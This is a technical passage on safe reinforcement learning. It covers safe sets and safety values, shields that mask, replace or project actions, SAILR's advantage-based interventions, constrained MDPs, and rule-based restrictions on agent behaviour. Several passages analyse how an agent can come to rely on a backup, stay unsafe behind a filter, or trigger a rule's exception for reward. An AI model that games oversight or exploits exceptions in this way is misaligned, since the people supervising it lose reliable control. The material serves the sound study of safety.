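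Some methods reward the robot for actions that people used in takeovers. An ordinary value update would spread this bonus to earlier states that lead to a takeover, so the robot could assign high values to situations in which it needs rescuing. *Q-OIL* (2026) therefore learns two sets of values. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of the next state from the first set, so the bonus affects the choice of action at the takeover but not the values of earlier states.

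## Backup policies that take over near dangerous states

Preventing accidents is a common reason for fixing an agent's behaviour in some states. The designer chooses a safe set of states, in which the system can stay without coming to harm, and supplies a backup policy that can keep it there. The agent chooses freely until it reaches the edge of the set, where the backup takes over. Unlike a limit on average harm, which allows accidents if they are rare enough, a safe set with a reliable backup prevents them entirely, even while the agent is still learning.

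### Safe sets and safety values

Suppose a car drives towards a wall along a track divided into squares. At each step the agent raises the car's speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it the same, and the car then moves forward a number of squares equal to its new speed. It crashes if there are not enough free squares ahead.

A car at speed 4 that brakes at every step advances 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares before it stops. From speed v, it needs v(v−1)/2 squares. If a car at speed 4 has only 5 free squares ahead, no action can prevent a crash.

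| Free squares ahead at speed 4 | Actions after which the car can still stop |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | none |
| 6 to 9 | brake |
| 10 to 14 | brake, hold |
| 15 or more | brake, hold, accelerate |

The backup policy brakes, so it must take over while braking can still prevent a crash. At speed 4, C must therefore include the states with 6 to 9 free squares, where the car is undamaged and can still stop. If C contained only states where a crash has happened or is certain, the backup could not prevent any crashes.

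Checking only the immediate result of an action is not enough either. A car with 6 free squares ahead can hold speed 4 for one step without crashing. But that leaves only 2 free squares, and the car will crash on the next step because it advances 3 squares even if it brakes.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept an action only if every state it can lead to is harmless and offers at least one acceptable action. A system that starts in such a state therefore always has an acceptable action. The check is simplest when the designer has already computed a control invariant set, in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside the set. The program then only has to confirm that the next state is in the set.

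A safety value function describes the largest possible safe set. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative only in harmful states. For the car, g can be the number of free squares, or −1 after a crash. The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if the agent acts as safely as possible. When actions have certain results, it satisfies

V_safe(s) = min { g(s), max_a V_safe(s′) }

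where s′ is the state that follows a. The equation takes a minimum where the ordinary Bellman equation adds rewards, so a wide margin later cannot make up for a crash. At speed 4, the safety value is 1 with 7 free squares, 0 with 6 and −1 with 5. The safe set contains all states where it is at least 0. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also let an opponent choose the disturbances, so that their safe set holds in the worst case.

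This equation is not a contraction, so learning methods use a discounted version:

V(s) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max_a V(s′) }

Discounting mixes the present margin into the result and can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. For the car with 5 free squares at speed 4, the discounted value is about −0.05 at γ = 0.9 but 0.81 at γ = 0.8. In general, the sign is reliable only as γ approaches 1.

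Finding the safe set is often the hardest part. Krasowski and colleagues note that one standard method is infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. Other methods approximate the set and may reject some safe actions, but they must never accept an unsafe one. The safety guarantee also depends on a model that covers everything the real system can do and on sensors whose errors stay within known bounds. If the approximation is too cautious, it may allow the agent only trivial behaviour, such as staying at the side of the road.

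### Masking, replacement and projection

With 12 free squares at speed 4, the car can safely brake or hold its speed, but not accelerate. The backup is needed only if the agent intends to accelerate, so the state alone does not determine whether an override occurs. Programs that make this check are known as shields or safety filters. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. With a finite list of actions, the program sets their probabilities to 0 and scales up the others until they sum to 1.
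- Replacement lets the agent choose first. If the action is unsafe, the program executes one from a failsafe controller instead, or a random safe action.
- Projection also lets the agent choose first, but executes the safe action closest to the intended one.

Suppose the agent's policy accelerates with probability 0.5, holds with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2. The table shows what the car does in this state under each mechanism.

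| Mechanism | Accelerate | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| replacement by braking | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The highest attainable value is the same in all four filtered cases because the agent can always choose the best safe action. The mechanisms differ in what the agent experiences while it is learning.

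Projection tends to keep the system near the edge of the safe set. If the car holds speed 4, it will have 8 free squares and will have to brake on the next step. If it brakes now, it will have 9 free squares at speed 3 and can then brake or hold. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments: after the agent intended a few unsafe actions in a row, very few safe actions remained.

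When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. The safety condition can be expressed as a control barrier function, which limits how fast a measure of safety may fall and tightens the limit near the edge of the safe set. Alternatively, the program can search for a sequence of actions that ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. It executes the first action and searches again at the next step. If it finds no solution, it continues with the previous sequence, which then serves as the backup policy.

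### The benchmark comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared the mechanisms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady against disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They used five versions of common learning algorithms, with ten training runs each. None of the filtered agents broke the safety limits, but unfiltered agents did even after training had converged.

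On the quadrotor task, replacement with random safe actions earned more reward on average than masking or projection, and it intervened less often than projection.

Results also depended on which action and reward were recorded for learning after an override. Recording the intended action and subtracting a penalty from the reward worked best with both replacement and projection. Agents trained this way were overridden least and earned more than the average unfiltered agent. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the agent's own policy is less likely to have produced it, which is a problem especially for on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

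The ranking of the mechanisms may not carry over to other tasks. Masking had previously been used only with finite lists of actions, and Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous actions requires the safe actions to form a box around the centre of the full range. This can exclude many safe actions, and the method gave mixed results on the quadrotor. With projection, small numerical errors left the optimisation problem without a solution. In earlier work that Krasowski and colleagues survey, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection in a driving task, and a failsafe controller did better than random safe actions in energy management.

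One study found that, for continuous actions, a failsafe controller with a penalty was simple to build and among the best performers. It did not recommend projection unless the designer already had a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

### Unsafe policies behind a filter

An agent can do well with a filter and still have an unsafe policy. Suppose the car's acceleration can take any value, but only values of 0 or less are safe. Projection turns intended accelerations of 1, 2 and 5 into 0, so they all lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

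An accurate estimate of the values of intended actions is therefore flat across the unsafe range, so an algorithm that improves its policy by following the estimate's slope has no slope to follow there. An agent that intends an acceleration of 2 may keep intending it, and without the filter the car would speed up towards the wall. The agent can also lose value while the filter is in place. If the best acceleration is −1, the agent keeps getting an acceleration of 0 and never finds the better action.

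Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent whose action is overruled from outside does not learn to avoid that action, and proposes masking actions inside the agent instead. But if the mask sets an action's probability to 0, the agent also cannot learn from experience to correct its underlying preference for that action. If the mask is removed after training, that preference may be as unsafe as it was before training.

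The usual remedy with projection is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the intended and the executed action. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 2 for an intended acceleration of 2 and 0.5 for an intended acceleration of 1. The value estimate then rises towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues report that such penalties often work better than constant ones or none, and that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors in 2025.

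Markgraf and colleagues also compared two places to put the filter during training. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns the values of its intended actions. If it is the last step of the policy, the agent learns the values of executed actions, and the algorithm traces the effect of each parameter through the projection. They prove that the optimal value function is the same in both cases.

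For some algorithms with random policies, the updates are also identical whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment, but with deterministic policies they differ. If the filter is part of the policy, a change in the blocked direction has no effect on the executed action, so the slope there is always zero. If the filter is part of the environment, the learned value estimate is usually imperfect, and its errors can create a slope that moves the policy out of the flat range.

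Treating the filter as part of the environment and placing it inside the policy were compared on a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation past obstacles and the control of a building's energy use, with seven training runs per method. With a deterministic policy and no penalties, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods were about equal. Several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With penalty terms added, the best version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

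The results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and a designer with a new task would have to search for a suitable weight. Penalties did not always help. In the navigation task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, they slightly reduced the return of an algorithm with a random policy.

### SAILR

Some backups are available only during training, for instance because they need a person or a slow planning program. The agent must then learn to be safe without them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) developed SAILR, a method for this case.

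The system receives a cost of 1 when it enters an unsafe region, which it can never leave again. Let Q̄(s,a) be the expected discounted cost of taking a once and following the backup policy μ from then on. This is a discounted probability of failure. Q̄(s,μ) is its average over the backup's own actions in s. The backup takes over when

Q̄(s,a) − Q̄(s,μ) > η

where η is a margin set in advance. The left-hand side is an advantage, calculated from cost instead of reward.

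Suppose η is 0.05 and the backup would fail with probability 0.10. The agent may then take an action with a failure probability of 0.13, but not one with 0.20. In a state where the backup would fail with probability 0.90, the agent may still take an action with a failure probability of 0.92. A rule that blocked every action above a fixed risk, such as 0.20, would override any action the agent chose in that state, although the backup could hardly help.

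Training repeats four steps:

- The learning algorithm supplies its current policy.
- The agent follows this policy until it intends an action that the rule rejects, and the backup then takes over in the real environment.
- The training record ends at the takeover. It contains the rejected action with a reward of −1, but none of the backup's actions.
- The algorithm updates the policy from this record as if it came from an ordinary problem.

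The agent learns in a substitute problem where the episode ends with a penalty when the backup policy takes over. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this problem, because the safety requirement is no longer a separate constraint.

### Two ways of scoring a takeover

The alternative to ending the episode is to let it continue and count the reward the backup earns, as in the advised Bellman equation. In the two-state example, suppose a backup takes over in s2 whatever the agent intends, and takes the good action, a1, with probability 0.8. It then earns 20 × 0.8 − 10 = 6 on average.

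| Score for the takeover | Value of a2 in s1 | Choice in s1 | Earned with the backup | Earned without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end with −1 | −1 | a1 | 1 | 1 |
| count the backup's 6 | 6 | a2 | 6 | between −10 and 10 |

With the −1 penalty, the agent avoids s2. If it instead counts the reward collected by the backup, it enters s2 and relies on the backup. If the backup will always be there, entering s2 is the best choice, and the penalty reduces the total reward by 5 per episode.

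If the backup is absent in deployment, an agent that enters s2 has to choose its own action. Its choice there had no effect during training, so it has not learned to prefer a1. Suppose the backup is present with probability q. An agent that would otherwise take a2 earns 16q − 10 on average by entering s2, which exceeds the sure reward of 1 only if q is above about 0.69. If the agent would otherwise choose between a1 and a2 with equal probability, q only needs to be above about 0.17.

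Penalties like those Krasowski and colleagues tested fall between these two methods. If the agent counts the backup's 6 and subtracts a penalty of 2, entering s2 is worth 4 and the agent still relies on the backup. The penalty has to exceed 5 to keep the agent out of s2.

Ending the episode with a reward of −1 does not always keep the agent away either. If a2 in s1 also gave a reward of 3 for moving to s2, entering s2 would be worth 3 − 1 = 2, and the agent would accept the takeover. Wagener and colleagues therefore require every state to have at least one action that does not trigger the backup. For example, if the rule in s2 rejects a2 but allows a1, the agent can enter s2, take a1 and receive 10 without triggering the backup.

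SAILR's rule meets this requirement whenever η is 0 or more. The action with the lowest Q̄ in a state is never riskier than the backup's average, so the rule always allows it. Wagener and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the best policy in the substitute problem never triggers a takeover.

### SAILR's guarantees and experiments

The safety guarantee during training follows from the performance difference lemma, with costs in place of rewards. If Q̄ is exact and η is 0, no executed action is on average riskier than the backup, so the filtered agent is at least as safe as the backup from the starting state. A positive margin allows extra risk at each step, which can add up to η/(1−γ) over time. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.001 can raise the discounted failure probability by at most 0.1. A margin of 0.01 gives a limit of 1, which is no guarantee because a probability can never rise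 by more than 1.

For deployment without the backup, let k be the size of the penalty, which is 1 in the main version of SAILR. Suppose the learned policy comes within ε of the best return in the substitute problem, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Wagener and colleagues prove that

- its failure probability exceeds that of the same policy with the filter by at most ε/k;
- its return is below that of any comparison policy by at most (k + 1/(1−γ))P + ε, where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger a takeover.

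At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so an ε of 0.5 would normally count as very accurate learning. With k = 1, however, the failure probability can still rise by as much as 0.5. Raising k to 10 lowers that limit to 0.05 and, if P is 0.01, increases the first term of the return bound only from 1.01 to 1.1. A larger penalty therefore seems worthwhile, provided the algorithm still solves the substitute problem equally well.

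The return bound also shows the price of the filter, because P is large when the best policy would often trigger a takeover.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for circling at high speed but had to stay within a region narrower than the circle. A two-legged running robot, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. To make the filter more cautious, Wagener and colleagues estimated Q̄ with a cost that rises near the unsafe region instead of one that is 0 until failure.

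On the point robot, all versions of SAILR outperformed the competing methods, which optimised reward under an explicit safety constraint. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations in training, and its return in deployment was comparable to that of constrained policy optimisation, the best-known competitor.

One version for the half-cheetah used a simple rule that predicted the link's height after the intended action. It had no violations in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states without an allowed action, so the agent could not learn to avoid takeovers. Versions that predicted several steps ahead were consistently safe in deployment.

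### A joint value function for reward and safety

Safety filters usually come from a separate calculation that ignores the task. Rao and colleagues criticise this design because the filter acts only near the edge of the safe set. If the agent's policy keeps steering outwards there, control alternates between the policy and the filter, and the motion becomes jerky. They instead train a single policy on a value function that combines reward and safety.

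Let Y(s,a) be the discounted safety value of taking a and then following the current policy. Without the worst-case disturbances that Rao and colleagues also include, their equation is

Q(s,a) = (1−γ) min { r(s,a), g(s) } + γ min { r(s,a) + E[max_b Q(s′,b)], Y(s,a) }

where E averages over the next state s′. The equation treats 1−γ as the probability that the episode ends, in which case the agent gets the lower of its reward and its safety margin. If the episode continues, the safety value caps the value of the task.

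Suppose one action has a task value of 8 and a safety value of 10, and another has a task value of 12 and a safety value of 3. Ignoring the end-of-episode term, their capped values are 8 and 3, so the agent takes the first action. The agent improves its value by becoming safer in states where the cap applies, and by earning more reward elsewhere. The states where the cap applies correspond to C, but the agent learns which states these are, and no outside policy chooses its actions there.

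The result depends on the scale of the safety margin. If all margins were 10 times as large, the second action would have a safety value of 30, the cap would no longer apply, and the agent would prefer that action, with a value of 12. Rao and colleagues therefore assume that the designer has scaled the margin to match the task's returns.

If Y is fixed, the operator is a contraction, because capping two numbers at the same level cannot move them further apart. But Y depends on the agent's policy. A small change in Q can change which action is best, which may change Y a lot, so the proof does not extend to learning Q and Y together. The same difficulty arises with overrides that depend on the agent's policy.

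Rao and colleagues deal with this by updating Y much faster than Q, so the safety values can adjust to each policy before it changes noticeably. For finite tables, they prove that the estimates converge to a set of solutions and that the resulting policy maximises reward while keeping the system safe at all times.

Reported tests on simulated control tasks, using neural networks and worst-case disturbances, showed stable training and near-zero safety violations afterward. The agent starts without a known safe set and must learn the safety values from experience, so the method lacks the protection during training that a verified filter provides.

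## Combining fixed behaviour with expected-cost limits and formal rules

A backup policy at the edge of a safe set is meant to prevent harm altogether. This is impossible or impractical for some harms. For example, most useful drugs have side effects, and every delivery robot uses energy. In such cases, the designer can allow the harm but limit its expected total.

A constrained Markov decision process adds three things to an ordinary one: a cost c(s,a) for each state and action, separate from the reward; a starting distribution ρ, where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s; and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most d.

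### Reward and cost under fixed advice

For a composite policy μ, the value V_μ follows from the Bellman equation for a given policy. The expected discounted cost K_μ satisfies the same equation with c in place of r:

K_μ(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) K_μ(s′) ]

The agent chooses π in F to maximise Σ_s ρ(s)V_μ(s), subject to the expected-cost limit Σ_s ρ(s)K_μ(s) ≤ d.

Costs in the advised states count towards the limit, although the agent cannot change its actions there. It can reduce the expected cost only by incurring less cost in the free states or by visiting high-cost advised states less often. If the lowest expected cost it can achieve this way exceeds d, no composite policy meets the limit. A designer can check this in advance by solving the advised Bellman equation for the cost alone, with a minimum over actions in the free states instead of a maximum.

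Suppose the advice in s2 of the two-state example is to take a1 with probability 0.8, and a1 in s2 now costs 1 as well as earning 10. All other actions cost nothing. Then s2 has value 6 and expected cost 0.8. Without a cost limit, an agent in s1 would always go to s2. With an expected-cost limit of 0.4, it can go there at most half the time, so its best expected return is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5.

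Entering s2 instead of taking the sure reward adds 5 to the reward and 0.8 to the cost. Each extra unit of permitted cost is therefore worth 5/0.8 = 6.25 in reward.

An agent free to choose its action in s2 would enter s2 with probability 0.4 and always take a1 there, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. Because it would never take a2, it would get 9 in extra reward for each unit of cost.

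| Limit | Chance of entering s2 under the advice | Reward under the advice | Reward if free in s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 6 | 8.2 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Fixing the advice lowers the value by 4 when the cost limit is loose but by only 1.1 when the limit is 0.4, because the agent then visits s2 less often anyway.

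The expected-cost limit applies to the average over episodes, so a limit of 0.4 still allows the full cost of 1 in 40% of episodes. That may be acceptable for a side effect but not for a collision.

### Random choices and the starting state

With fixed advice alone, the agent never needs to randomise, and the same choices are best from every starting state. The proof compared actions one state at a time. That doesn't work under an expected-cost limit, because whether an action keeps the agent within the limit depends on the costs it incurs in other states. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) notes that limits on the expected state at each step also link the decisions in different states, so working backwards from the final step no longer finds the best policy.

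In s1, action a1 earns 1 at no cost, and a2 earns 6 but exceeds the cost limit of 0.4. A deterministic agent must therefore take a1 and earn 1, while an agent that chooses each action with probability 0.5 earns 3.5 on average.

A linear program finds the best mixture. Its unknowns x(s,a) are the expected discounted numbers of times that the process executes a in s. The total reward Σ r(s,a)x(s,a) and the total cost Σ c(s,a)x(s,a) are both linear in these unknowns. So is the condition that visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

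Σ_a x(s′,a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_s,a P(s′|s,a) x(s,a)

Fixed advice adds the condition x(s,a) = π_c(a|s) Σ_b x(s,b) in each advised state, and this condition is also linear. Dividing x(s,a) by Σ_b x(s,b) gives the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. Counting the equations shows that, with one cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one unadvised state.

Some larger problems don't require randomising. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that deterministic optimal policies exist for a class of problems in which no single next state has positive probability. The agent can then use randomness in the environment instead of flipping a coin. For instance, if s1 included an irrelevant sensor reading spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent could enter s2 whenever the reading was below 0.5.

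The best choice in s1 also depends on how often episodes start in s2, where the agent has no influence on the cost.

| Probability of starting in s2 | Expected cost from those starts | Best chance of entering s2 from s1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| above 0.5 | above 0.4 | no policy meets the limit | none |

The reward stays at 3.5 because the limit allows visits to s2 in half of all episodes, whatever causes them. If every episode starts in s2, the expected cost is 0.8 and the agent cannot reduce it. An agent free to choose its action in s2 could still meet the limit by taking a1 there with probability 0.4, but its reward would be −2.

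*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Haviv in which the agent should act differently in the same state depending on where it started. From state x, the process moves with equal probability to state y or to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. In y, action b earns $20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time, while action a earns $10 and is safer. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. An agent that starts in y can therefore take b. If an agent that starts in x always took b in y, its average would be 15%, so among deterministic policies it can only use a.

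Chong and colleagues resolve this by adjusting the limit during the episode. After the unavoidable region uses up its share of the limit, only 5% remains for y, and under that stricter limit a is the best deterministic choice. An agent that replans mid-episode therefore needs to use the remaining limit, not the original one.

They also recommend that limits apply only to what the agent controls. In the two-state example, the agent controls whether it enters s2 from s1, but not whether it starts in s2. If half the episodes start in s2 and only the other half count towards the limit of 0.4, the agent can always enter s2 from s1, but the total expected cost is then 0.8. The rule is therefore fairer to the agent but doesn't protect whoever bears the cost.

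### Finding the policy with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on cost. The agent maximises r(s,a) − λc(s,a) instead of r(s,a), which is an ordinary problem that the advised Bellman equation solves. After each round, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max { 0, λ + η(K − d) }

Here K is the expected cost of the current policy and η is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises while K is above the limit and falls while K is below it.

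With a multiplier λ on cost, s2 is worth 6 − 0.8λ. If λ is below 6.25, the agent always enters s2, and λ rises because the cost of 0.8 exceeds the limit. If λ is above 6.25, the agent never enters s2 and λ falls. At 6.25, both choices in s1 are worth 1, and entering s2 half the time meets the cost limit exactly.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that knowing the right multiplier λ is not enough to find the right policy. Given λ = 6.25, a standard algorithm may return a deterministic policy, which here either breaks the limit or earns only 1. If the algorithm updates the policy and λ together, it may alternate between these two policies. Their average can be correct even though neither policy is, so a developer who deploys the last one would still have the wrong policy.

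Ding and colleagues prove that the policies produced by two modified algorithms converge to an optimal policy. The first algorithm adds terms that favour random policies and small multipliers. The second uses the gradient from the previous step to damp oscillation, and it converges faster.

Both results require some policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The multiplier λ is then at most the reward that policy gives up, divided by the gap between its cost and the limit. Never entering s2 gives up 2.5 in reward and keeps the cost 0.4 below the limit, so the bound is 6.25, which is also the multiplier's exact value. When every episode starts in s2, no such policy exists, K − d is always 0.4, and λ rises forever. A multiplier that does not level off can therefore be a sign that the advice alone exceeds the limit.

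The multiplier also helps when the starting distribution changes. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that

Σ_s ρ(s)W(s) + λd

is an upper bound on the best reward for any starting distribution ρ, where λ and the state values W at that price come from a single solved case. In the example, W is 1 in both states, so the bound is 1 + 6.25 × 0.4 = 3.5 for every ρ. This is exact as long as at most half the episodes start in s2. Above that, the bound is still 3.5 although no policy meets the limit, so a designer has to check the lowest attainable cost separately.

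### From written rules to restrictions on actions

Experts often state their rules in words, without giving a cost or a probability. A prescription such as the red-light rule creates advised states, whereas a prohibition such as "never overtake on a bend" only removes an action from the states it covers.

Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2019), in *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising*, let an operator combine strict and lenient rules. Their Advice-MDP has five types of advice: goal states, forbidden states, desired states, undesired states, and actions forbidden in particular states. The planner applies them in a fixed order:

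- It removes the forbidden actions.
- It finds the best compromise between reaching goals and avoiding forbidden states.
- Among equally good options, it balances desired states against undesired ones.

The planner counts expected visits separately for each type of state. If two plans both reach two goals and cross five desired states, a plan that crosses seven undesired states and no forbidden ones is better than a plan that crosses one forbidden state and no undesired ones. With a single reward function, enough undesired states would outweigh a forbidden one.

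However, only the bans on actions are strict. A robot may still cross a forbidden state if it has no other way to reach its goal. To prevent this, an operator must forbid the actions that lead to that state.

To choose an action, the algorithm calculates how far each count falls short of the best value attainable when considering only that type of advice, relative to the range of values available in that state. It then compares these shortfalls in the order above. The method is approximate, but in Vanhée and colleagues' tests it always found an optimal route when the robot could avoid all forbidden and undesired states.

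They tested it on a wheeled robot for surveillance and disaster work. The operator drew advice on a map, and the system replanned within two seconds. In one task the floor had a virtual hole that the robot's sensors could not detect.

| Method | Time to complete the task (s) | Operator's time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without advice | robot falls in | 0 |
| Advice drawn on the map | 43.4 | 8.1 |
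| Rejecting plans until one is safe | 75.2 | 34.9 |
| Remote control | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Pruning actions during learning | 316.7 | 472.7 |

Remote control was the fastest, but it required the operator's attention throughout, whereas a drawn area stays valid for later trips. These are averages over only 12 or 20 trials (the paper gives both figures).

### Rules about sequences and probabilities

Some rules cannot be checked from the current state alone. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, give the example of a robot at a party that must serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest. Whether it may serve a drink depends on what the guest has already received. They write such rules in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and translate each formula into a finite automaton, a small machine whose state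 records how far the rule has been satisfied.

Adding the automaton's state to the environment's state makes it possible to check the rule at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues then use extra reward to encourage compliance. A designer could also fix behaviour in the enlarged problem by forbidding the robot to serve a drink whenever the automaton's state shows that the guest has already had one.

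Rules about probabilities are harder to turn into advised states. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that collects flags in a building with security cameras and must reach the exit undetected with probability at least 0.75. Two of the monitored doorways have detection probabilities of 0.15 and 0.21 in full view of the camera, and 0.05 and 0.07 at the edge of its view. A robot that passes through each doorway once stays undetected with probability 0.85 × 0.79 = 0.67 in full view and 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.88 at the edge. Neither doorway breaks the rule on its own, even in full view, so the rule restricts the whole policy, as a cost limit does.

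Mason and colleagues therefore build a simplified model with far fewer states and use a program called a model checker to find high-level policies that satisfy the rule. A verified policy then fixes some of the robot's choices, and the robot learns the rest. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model represents the risks accurately.

### Deontically constrained policy improvement

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build such a rule into the search for a policy. "Deontic" refers to the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A typical rule in their work is that, with probability at least 0.85, the robot must avoid a hazard until it reaches its goal. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the rule and goes through the states one at a time:

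- It calculates the probability of satisfying the rule from each state under the current policy.
- For each action in the state under review, it calculates this probability if the robot takes the action once and then follows the current policy.
- It keeps the actions whose probability reaches the threshold.
- If the most valuable of them improves on the current action, it changes the policy.

The algorithm stops when a full round changes nothing. According to the paper's theorem, the resulting policy satisfies the rule and is a local optimum, so no permitted change in a single state would improve it.

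A local optimum can be far from the best policy. In a test with six states, the best permitted policy was worth 78.71, but the algorithm started at 14.64 and stopped at 26.03. The initial policy differed from a best one in only one state, but the algorithm first changed the action in a different state and never corrected the one that differed. This may be partly because the algorithm requires the threshold probability to be met from almost every state, while the rule requires it only from the start. Under the best policy, the robot reaches the target with probability 0.5 from the start, but it can't reach the target from the state where the correction was needed.

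Accepting random permitted actions some of the time can help the algorithm escape. In a second test, 42 of 100 runs found the best policy at the best setting. Makarova and Abbas also consider only deterministic policies, which can be a disadvantage for the same reason as with cost limits. A deterministic agent in the example would earn 1 instead of 3.5 under the rule "enter s2 with probability at most 0.5".

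The guarantee that the resulting policy satisfies the rule can fail when an action can lead back to the same state. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it spends in s, and a rule requires it to reach t, where it earns nothing, with probability at least 0.5. Its initial policy is to go to t. Staying in s once and then going still reaches t with certainty, so the algorithm permits staying. Staying is also more valuable, so the algorithm adopts it, and the robot stays in s forever, never reaching t. As with the idling machine, a single deviation has a different effect from a permanent one. Checking the rule for the complete new policy before accepting a change would prevent this failure.

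### Conflicting rules

Suppose one rule forbids a1 in s2 and another forbids a2 there. No permitted action remains in s2, so its value is undefined, and the agent must treat every action that might lead there as forbidden. In s1 it can still take a1 and earn 1. If a third rule forbids a1 in s1, the starting state also has no permitted action, so no permitted policy exists. A designer can find such cases before deployment by repeatedly removing actions that may lead to a state without permitted actions, until nothing changes or the starting state has no actions left.

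Advice can also conflict with a prohibition. If π_c takes a2 in s2 with probability 0.2 and a rule forbids a2, the designer must decide which takes precedence. If the prohibition takes precedence, the rescaled advice always takes a1. This raises the value of s2 from 6 to 10, but it also raises the expected cost of s2 from 0.8 to 1, so a policy that met the cost limit may now exceed it.

One way to settle conflicts is to allow exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses defeasible norms, which are rules that another rule can defeat in certain circumstances. For example, the duty to wait at a red light may not apply when a police officer waves the car through. The advised states are those where the light is red and no officer is signalling. This is safe only if the agent cannot cause the exception itself, since it would otherwise have a reason to do so whenever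 following the rule reduces its reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), a theorem prover applies rules of this kind to each state during training and determines whether the agent's action should be punished, so the designer does not have to list the states where each rule applies.

Another approach gives each rule a weight and accepts the least serious violation. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) scores each choice by its highest weighted count of violations in any situation consistent with what the agent knows. If the rule against a1 in s2 has weight 1 and the rule against a2 has weight 3, the agent should take a1. Weights can also give a specific rule priority over a general one, or represent duties that arise only after another violation, such as the duty to report an accident. But the designer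 must choose weights that produce the intended priorities when several rules interact.

When the advice itself exceeds a cost limit, the agent can still avoid increasing the excess. Tercan and Ozay measure how far a policy's cost exceeds the limit and how much less reward it earns than the best policy under a limit relaxed by that amount. If every episode starts in s2, the excess is 0.4 and the shortfall in reward is 0. No other choice by the agent would bring the cost within the limit, so the designer has to change the advice, raise the limit or prevent episodes from starting in s2.

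## Partial advice: mixed policies, imperfect compliance and changed rewards

Advice does not have to apply on every visit to a state. A driving instructor may take the wheel at a difficult junction on one approach in five, or an override may depend on a sensor that works only some of the time. Let λ(s), between 0 and 1, be the probability that the advice policy decides in state s. Otherwise the agent decides. The value of the state is then

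V(s) = (1 − λ(s)) max_a Q(s,a) + λ(s) Σ_a π_c(a|s) Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is again the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. If λ is 1 in C and 0 in F, this is the advised Bellman equation. The interruption probability θ·I(s) in Orseau and Armstrong's model is another example of λ(s).

In the two-state example, advice to take a2 in s2 that applies with probability λ has the same effect as advice that is right with probability 1 − λ, so the agent should go to s2 if λ is below 0.45. Advice that applies with probability λ in s1 would change how often the agent chooses there, but not which choice is best. In general, λ(s) affects the best action in s only if the process can return to s.

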